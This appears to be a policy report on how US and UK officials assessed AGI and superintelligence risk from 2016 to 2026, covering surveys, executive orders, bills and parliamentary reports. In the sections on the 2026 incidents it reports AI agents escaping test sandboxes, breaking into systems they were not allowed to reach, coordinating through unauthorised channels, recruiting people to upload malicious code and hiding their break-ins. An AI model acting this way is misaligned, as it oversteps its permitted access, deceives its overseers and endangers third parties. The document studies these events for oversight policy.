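A dispute in *MIT Technology Review* that autumn gives more direct evidence of what experts believed. Three weeks before the Council's report, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). Etzioni had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 answered. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

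Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, so the answers could not show whether the fellows thought superintelligence was dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 40 years could still have been worried about it in 2016.

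Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, but Etzioni's numbers support the Council's date and fit Müller and Bostrom's results better than the argument suggested. Etzioni's "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level machines an even chance by 2050, and then superintelligence an even chance within another 30 years. Most of them would presumably have chosen the same answer as Etzioni's fellows.

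The consensus on timing therefore seems to have been real, at least among senior researchers. But the Council reported when experts expected such machines and left out how dangerous they thought the machines might be.

### The history of over-optimism

The Council's best defence is that earlier predictions of AI progress, such as Herbert Simon's about chess, had been too optimistic. An official who had believed every confident forecast since the 1950s would have prepared for General AI too early several times.

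But the boldest predictions came from famous individuals, and polls of larger groups were often cautious. Müller and Bostrom recount that when Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s how long human-level computing would take, only 1% chose ten years and 17% chose 20. At a 2006 conference for AI's 50th anniversary, 41% of respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought doing so would take more than 50 years.

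The Council also noted that AI had recently progressed faster than experts expected. The best AI error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. The Council discounted early dates for General AI because past optimistic forecasts had failed, but it did not apply the same caution to late dates after this surprise.

### Self-driving cars as a check

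Forecasts about self-driving vehicles offer some evidence of whether official advisers predict nearer-term technology more accurately. In January 2017, JASON wrote that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that they were "limited less by technology than by policy".

Arizona is a fair test of whether policy was the main obstacle to driverless taxis, because from 2015 it welcomed self-driving cars with very few rules. Even there, Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public around Phoenix until October 2020, and its cars were still making serious mistakes in 2026. Rules did matter elsewhere, and JASON's sentence would have been closer to the truth in 2024, but in 2017 the technology was not ready.

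The FAA made a similar error when it forecast several times as many commercial drones as owners later registered. Both forecasts were too optimistic about machines that move around in the physical world, while the Council now looks too pessimistic about machines that do cognitive work. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give officials little reason to trust their near-term forecasts more than their long-term ones.

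## How has the US government's judgement changed since 2016?

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council treated General AI as a distant possibility. American officials now treat AGI as something companies might build soon, as an advantage that China could gain first and as a danger to national security. They disagree about what to do. In 2024 an official commission urged Congress to race for AGI. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would instead let the government block dangerous models, and one would let it limit how fast AI improves.

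### The JASON study of 2017

The Defense Department had asked JASON, its scientific advisers, four questions about how close researchers were to a science of general machine intelligence, or General AI. Robots worked well in predictable settings but badly in uncertain ones, and the department believed that fixing this would require such a science.

JASON's answers, published in January 2017, were mostly discouraging. Researchers had not made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would need, because progress was still coming one field at a time. Deep learning could cope with some open settings, such as city streets, but not because anyone had built elements of general intelligence. Scientists did not understand human social thinking well enough to design machines that people would trust. The last question, from the 2015 open letter on AI safety, was whether anyone could verify that such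 machines would do what people wanted. JASON replied that the methods for this were immature.

JASON wrote that to "most computer scientists" the claimed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed", but it cited no survey. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the most-cited AI authors had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level machines at 8% on average, which is hard to reconcile with a general view that the worry was uninformed. JASON did quote the AI100 study, in which a panel of prominent researchers had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". But that panel looked only as far as 2030, and its finding was about whether the threat was imminent, not whether it was serious.

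JASON mainly argued that General AI was a small research area, with few people and little money, and that the fastest progress was happening elsewhere. This assumes that General AI would have to come from the people who said they were working on it. The systems that now come closest to it grew out of mainstream deep learning, which JASON had identified as the most successful field. The group also noticed that the boundary between AI and "hoped-for AGI" kept shifting as AI succeeded. Go, for example, had long seemed to require general intelligence. JASON took this as a reason not to read too much into each success, but it could equally have meant that ordinary methods were steadily taking over tasks that people had thought required general intelligence.

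The Federation of American Scientists summarised the study for a wider audience and added that sentient machines and robot revolts might always remain fiction. This did not address the concern of Nate Soares of MIRI, which did not depend on machines being sentient.

JASON listed 11 findings. It expected AI to be part of most future military systems and General AI to be "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the department. Using AI to help people do their jobs was much closer to practical use. It also found that only large organisations with huge datasets and many specialised chips could do an increasing share of the leading research. Its six recommendations were that the department should:

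- follow and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, including deep learning but not only that
- help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, with an emphasis on reliability and similar qualities
- keep its spending on General AI "modest"
- label its own large datasets and save operational data for research
- give researchers shared data and computing power
- look for uses of AI in small devices, and consider special chips for them

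The engineering advice was sound regardless of one's view of General AI. The finding about large organisations has also held up, since almost all later American policy on advanced AI concerns a handful of companies. JASON had heard mainly from academics, in unclassified briefings, which may be one reason it saw so little sign of what those companies would soon do.

### The National Security Commission, 2021

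Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members came from technology companies, universities and government. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leading AI power within a decade.

The commissioners said very little about general AI. They listed work towards more general AI among their research priorities, but they did not plan for machines that might escape human control. They worried about what people would do with AI. For example, the Chinese army might equip itself with better software, or a government might use AI to watch its citizens. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise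 from Russia and China.

In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mostly recommended ways to keep the US ahead in AI. It asked Congress to double spending on non-military AI research each year until it reached 32 billion dollars in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. Congress followed part of this advice in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about 52 billion dollars for the semiconductor industry.

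The commission therefore framed AI as a race between states before officials had named AGI as the goal. When AGI began to look possible, people who already believed they were in a race with China had a response ready.

### Biden's executive order, 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but it covers the risk of losing control of AI in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. Its three examples of such a threat are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

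The Council called the loss of control to superintelligent machines a "dystopian vision". Seven years later, a definition with legal consequences for companies included a modest version of that scenario.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report to the government. A developer had to describe its training plans, its protection of the finished model and the results of its safety tests if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That was roughly five times the estimated figure for GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, also had to report them. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

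10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A threshold of this kind is useful because a company knows before it starts training whether the rule applies, but computation is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would need a ninth of that by 2025, and its developer would no longer have to report it.

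The order let officials learn about dangerous models but gave them no new power to stop them. Separately, the National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover all the leading companies or make the test results public.

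President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

By then another official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had put AGI at the centre of its advice. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members to advise Congress on China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match people in every area of thought and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition comes close to describing superintelligence.

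They proposed that the government sign large multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give the project the highest priority rating in military procurement. Suppliers must fill orders with that rating before all others, so a chipmaker with orders from both an AGI laboratory and a maker of hospital scanners would have to serve the laboratory first. The recommendation included no measure for controlling AGI once somebody had built it.

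The best argument for the proposal is that a lead would give the United States time for safety work. Suppose it is two years ahead of China and learning to control AGI takes one year. It can stop to do that work and still finish first. But a public crash programme could make China start one too. If that cut the lead to six months, the United States would have to choose between using AGI it could not control and letting China build AGI first. The proposal helps only if it speeds up the United States more than it speeds up China, and the commissioners did not show that it would.

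The historical comparison also has two problems. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany was close to having one. In late 1944, an American intelligence team found documents showing that the German programme had made little progress, but the American project carried on. The commissioners likewise offered little evidence that China's government had a crash programme for AGI. The comparison is also weak because the builders of a bomb could expect it to stay in storage until somebody decided to use it, whereas the main fear about superintelligence is that it would act without anyone making that decision.

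Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, came out against the idea. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would respond if the United States raced for a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project, for example by attacking its data centres. Schmidt still believed in competition with China, but he took superintelligence seriously enough to think that an open race for it could itself start a conflict.

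### The Action Plan and the Pentagon's committee

The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but not the commission's AGI project. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, came from the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and the secretary of state Marco Rubio. It proposed more than 90 actions in areas such as data centres, exports of American AI and the use of AI in government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described the plan in one line as a call to remove "onerous regulations".

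America's AI Action Plan does not use the term AGI or propose limits on how capable AI should become. But it acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence, where mistakes can kill. It therefore calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which people who fear loss of control could support as readily as people who only want better weapons. It also calls for the government to test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, would lead the tests.

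A few months later, Congress used the annual defence act to require a Defense Department committee whose work includes artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legislators had proposed a steering committee on AGI, but the version that became law in December 2025 has a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The department had until 1 April 2026 to set it up under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members must study which technologies could lead to AGI, how far rivals such as China have got, and how people could keep the ability to override very advanced systems. They must report to Congress by the end of January 2027, and the committee ends in December 2027. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the same act included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and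 use AI.

The committee is the closest the United States has come to the early-warning system the Council proposed in 2016, though it serves one department and has less than two years to work. Its creation also reverses JASON's advice about priorities. JASON thought AGI would be a small matter for the Pentagon, but Congress has now told two of the Pentagon's most senior officials to plan for it.

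### Trump's executive order, June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, then quickly changed course.

In May the president postponed signing an order on frontier models because he feared it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He signed a milder version on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that it shortened the government review period from 90 days to 30.

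Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials design a classified test of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government select these partners together. They might include power grid operators or banks, so that they can repair weaknesses before criminals have similar tools.

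Trump's officials added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, though Congress could still create a licensing system by law. The administration has not always left the choice to companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would have to consider that officials might intervene anyway.

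Officials had 60 days to set up the voluntary system, while a law could have taken years. But the system fails if an important developer stays out, and the Research Service also warned that the test might cover too few models or the review might be too short. Thirty days could well be enough to find out whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems, but it is a short time to find out whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it isn't being monitored.

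The text again omits AGI, and it also omits the third danger in Biden's definition. A model good at deceiving its supervisors but mediocre at hacking could have met Biden's definition but might not qualify as a covered frontier model under Trump's. The Research Service describes this as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The two overlap, because a system would probably have to break into computers to escape its owners. But a hacking test measures whether a model could escape, and officials can learn little from it about whether the model would try. In a separate memorandum on 5 June, Trump did tell national security agencies to ensure that the AI they use is "steerable, and controllable".

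### "Super intelligence" becomes an official term

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term the Council had associated with science fiction. He had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

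Under the current definition, the term "super intelligence" in US official documents includes spam filters. The order is therefore not evidence that the government thinks superintelligence has arrived. But it makes official statements harder to interpret, because a foreign minister reading about American plans for "super intelligence" cannot tell from the term alone whether they concern loss of control or tax software.

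On 29 September, the day he signed the order, Trump also agreed safety standards with the leaders of the largest AI companies. The standards were voluntary, but the signatories called them "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

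Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force soon told laboratories to report incidents, after AI agents had repeatedly broken out of their tests over several months. In December it agreed the first deadlines with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

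These promises are more specific than anything in the 2016 report, but the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. NHTSA could fine Cruise over an incomplete crash report because companies had a legal duty to report, but the accord creates no such duty. The accord may still have some force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and its chairman is one of the two people the companies made their promises to.

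### What Congress would let the government stop

Several legislators want to give the government legal powers over AI developers instead. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

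*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The second point is a marked change from a year earlier, when Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from differing state rules.

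| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and growth in capabilities beyond limits that CAISI sets |

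The difference between controlling releases and controlling development matters a great deal to anyone who fears an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to design a better one, which then designs an even better one. If the government licensed only releases, officials might not be able to intervene until the company wanted to sell the third model. By then, the company could have been relying for months on models that nobody outside it had examined.

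The SAFE AI Act deals with this more directly. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. CAISI could also require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In 2016 the Council had advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, but ten years later a bipartisan group of legislators drafted a power that officials could use to prevent an intelligence explosion.

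Such limits would be difficult to apply. Officials would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, and they would have to notice when a laboratory exceeded the limit. Limits on inputs, such as the number of chips in a training run, are easier to check but share the weakness of Biden's threshold, because better methods can produce more capability from the same chips. The limits would also bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Someone who accepted the 2024 commission's argument would see this as giving up the American lead, while someone who thought that nobody yet knew how to control AGI would reply that the first country to build it might suffer the first disaster.

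The three sponsors describe the proposal more cautiously in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with fines for companies that break the rules. Maloy compares the proposal to asking companies to show that they have done their homework.

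The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary the emergency power almost at once, but most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in spring 2027, those provisions would apply from autumn 2028, when AGI might already exist if Demis Hassabis is right about the date. Even that schedule is optimistic, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that is not law by then must be reintroduced. The new Congress would also need the signature of a president who had cut a voluntary review from 90 days to 30, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

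## How have the British government and Parliament judged the risk?

British ministers said in 2021 that they took the danger of uncontrolled AGI seriously, and in 2023 they founded the first state body for testing frontier AI. Parliament's committees were mostly more sceptical. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee thought ministers were too preoccupied with remote dangers. By the end of 2026, however, a Commons committee wanted the government to have the power to halt dangerous AI. The prime minister had warned of a "dangerous tipping point" but had not proposed a law on frontier AI.

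### Parliament's first reports

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report. The MPs chose the subject after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They thought policymakers usually examined new technologies too late to influence them, and hoped this inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

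In their introduction, the MPs noted that nobody had yet developed general AI and that experts disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. Unlike the National Science and Technology Council, they gave no date of their own. They also quoted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

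The warning had little effect on the MPs' main proposals, which were a digital skills strategy, a leadership council for robotics, and a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise ministers and encourage public debate. Tania Mathias, the acting chair, thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. The government's reply, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017), came on 16 January 2017, about five weeks after the conventional deadline. In 2018 ministers set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had part of the role the MPs had proposed for the commission.

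A temporary Lords committee chaired by Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The peers saw little progress towards general AI and concentrated on narrow systems. They thought blanket regulation of AI was inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on existing regulators, much as the Council had in Washington.

They also proposed an ethical code with five principles, one of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The rule is sensible for weapons and fraud, but it assumes that people decide which powers a machine has. In 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody had given them permission to deceive.

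### Ministers take up AGI

The National AI Strategy of September 2021 was mostly about investment, skills and the wider use of AI, but it also said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine whose goals differ from what people want. This statement came more than a year before ChatGPT and went well beyond anything the Obama administration had said. In practice, the strategy committed officials only to assessing long-term risks and whether the government had enough technical expertise to understand them.

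In March 2023, ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators without a new law. By October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was preparing to host a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms as risks for the summit to consider. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, found too little evidence to rule out that future AI, if badly aligned or controlled, could pose an existential threat. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely.

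The finding that nobody could rule out the danger gave ministers a reason to learn more but little help in deciding how much to spend, because the chance could be one in ten or one in a million. Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over extinction and argued against rushing to regulate, but he founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models with the companies' consent. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.

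The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee ordered its priorities differently. In an interim report in August 2023, it listed 12 challenges for the governance of AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and jobs. The existential challenge came last, and the MPs attributed the fear to others: "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life." They added that if that was possible, governance had to protect national security. Ministers spoke more gravely about the danger but did not introduce the AI bill that the committee wanted that autumn.

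### The Lords' estimate of 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2 February 2024) gives the most precise British judgement on likelihood and timing. The committee thought that a catastrophe killing thousands of people in Britain was not likely within three years, though it could not rule one out. It considered it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten.

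The peers' wording is less reassuring than it sounds. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a chance of 80% to 90%. If the peers used the phrase in that sense, they left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2034, or roughly 1% to 2% a year. Few governments would tolerate such a risk from a nuclear power station. The peers probably meant a much smaller chance, but a minister could not tell from their wording how much smaller.

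According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. The committee also feared that a few large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Its chair, Tina Stowell, warned against missing a "potential AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon.

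Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records Lord Strasburger's objection to the findings when the Lords debated them. He argued that even a very unlikely existential disaster deserves precautions because there is no second chance, and he quoted the astronomer Martin Rees's comparison with fire insurance. But the committee had accepted that the government should keep watching for existential risks.

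Four days after the Lords report, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI once it understood the risks better, but they set no date.

### Pressure in the Lords

By early 2026, Labour had been in office for 18 months without introducing the binding rules it had promised for frontier developers. Some peers had become much more worried. The House of Lords Library quotes a question to ministers that cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on future autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". In a debate on 8 January, one peer feared that Britain had perhaps five years to protect people from superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Two weeks later, Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, asked about the government's promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

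On 3 February, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. The minister pointed to AISI's work and reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI growth plan. Ministers were now willing to repeat a forecast about a date only four years away, but did not present it as a reason for a new law.

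### The incidents of summer 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She noted that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the government was considering legal requirements.

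Three days later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a series of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In each one, people had set an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Agents had then done things their operators did not expect:

- They got round technical controls. One exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment.
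- They entered real computer systems that they were not supposed to reach.
- They set up their own channels of communication, in one case among hundreds of agents over several days.
- They tried to get real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

Narayan noted that all of these events happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some agents had been given impossible tasks, and some had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet. He thought established security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

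He also reported that every organisation affected had met its country's cybersecurity standards. Both statements can be true if the missing precautions were mainly the responsibility of those running the agents. In that case, better defences for hospitals and banks would solve only part of the problem, because the surest protection is to contain the agents where they run. Containment in Britain still depended on the companies' goodwill.

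These cases are better evidence about whether AI models can be contained than about whether they would rebel. Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and concluded that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their actions, but they too were working on a task that people had given them.

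The incidents matter even though they happened in tests, because laboratories run their most capable models in tests first, often months before anyone outside can use them. In AISI's own incident, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access but did not foresee what the agents would do with it. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

Another case showed how slowly governments can learn of AI incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

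Narayan announced 115 million pounds for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team that can respond when agents cause harm. Officials would also consider changes to cybersecurity guidance. He did not announce any duty for developers to report incidents or to let AISI examine their models, which left Onwurah's question about legal requirements open. Delay is risky because AI is progressing quickly. AISI had found in May that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. A major law can easily take two years, and at that rate the length of those tasks would grow about 28-fold in that time.

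### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also urged him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter.

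The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law, and few such bills pass without the government's help. The second reading was set for 13 November.

A written exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026) gives part of the government's reasoning. Zac Goldsmith, who had signed the letter, asked what ministers were discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Wood answered on 28 September that AISI shared information with its foreign counterparts. He added that existing regulators would govern most AI systems in the UK "at the point of use".

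That approach works for a program that screens job applicants, because the harm occurs when an employer uses it. It works badly for the danger the letter described, because a machine could escape its developers before it went on sale, and the summer's incidents all began before that stage.

The ban would have to apply before superintelligence existed, so officials would need a way to recognise projects that were heading towards it. In December 2025 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence, suggested to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the variety of the training data could serve as a test (transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He argued that a system trained only on DNA stays narrow, while general superintelligence would need nearly all the data there is. But today's chatbots also learn from very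 broad data, so this test would catch ordinary products too. Yampolskiy expected it to delay the problem at best.

A British ban would also leave American and Chinese laboratories free to continue, and Google DeepMind could move research from London to California. The signatories reasonably proposed combining the ban with an international agreement to address this. A country that has accepted a limit is better placed to ask others to do the same. Britain's gain would depend almost entirely on whether the United States and China followed.

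### A committee concerned with present harms

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, six days after he introduced his bill. The report is about quite different dangers. The MPs and peers described sexualised deepfake images of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason, and cameras that scan faces in public without consent. They concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy.

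At the hearing in December 2025, Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked two witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten. Yampolskiy chose 11. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, chose "a four or a five" and urged the committee to deal with present and future problems together. Mollick was cautious about forecasts. He recalled that in 2022 the best forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists had given it 8%. Two companies' systems did so in 2025.

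The report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights is closer to Mollick's advice to regulate the effects of existing AI. The committee wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions and a requirement that developers, as well as the organisations that use their products, check for harm in advance. The committee objected that powerful developers could pass liability to customers who were less able to find the faults.

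This last proposal could also help with long-term risk, because it would make developers legally responsible while they are still designing a system. But a regulator whose staff are experts in discrimination and privacy would not automatically know how to test whether an agent can escape. The government had not replied by its two-month deadline of 14 November.

### Guardrails for growth

Ministers said little about their plans that autumn. In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, that "the full range of potential interventions" was "under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

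Byrne's committee took evidence on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left because of safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

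Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, whose 11 members come from the three largest British parties of recent decades, argued that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and identified ten gaps in British safety rules. The right-hand column below draws on the committee's work and on the other events of 2026.

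| Gap | What Britain lacks | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | An official definition of the harms and risks that society will accept | Companies otherwise set their own limits |
| Access to models | A legal right to examine models | AISI needs each company's consent |
| Independent checks | Outside verification of safety claims | Companies can otherwise choose what evidence others see |
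| Internal use | Controls on training, containment and use inside a company | The incidents Narayan described all arose in testing or development |
| Evidence before release | A duty to show that a model is safe | A company can release a model first and study its dangers later |
| Incident reporting | A duty to tell the authorities | Australia's government learned of the June breach in September |
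| Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI can warn about a model but cannot block it |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that anyone can download | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Liability and redress | Adequate ways to hold companies responsible and compensate victims | Developers can pass liability to their customers |
| Whistleblowers | Enough protection for employees who speak out | Insiders may be the first to know of a danger |

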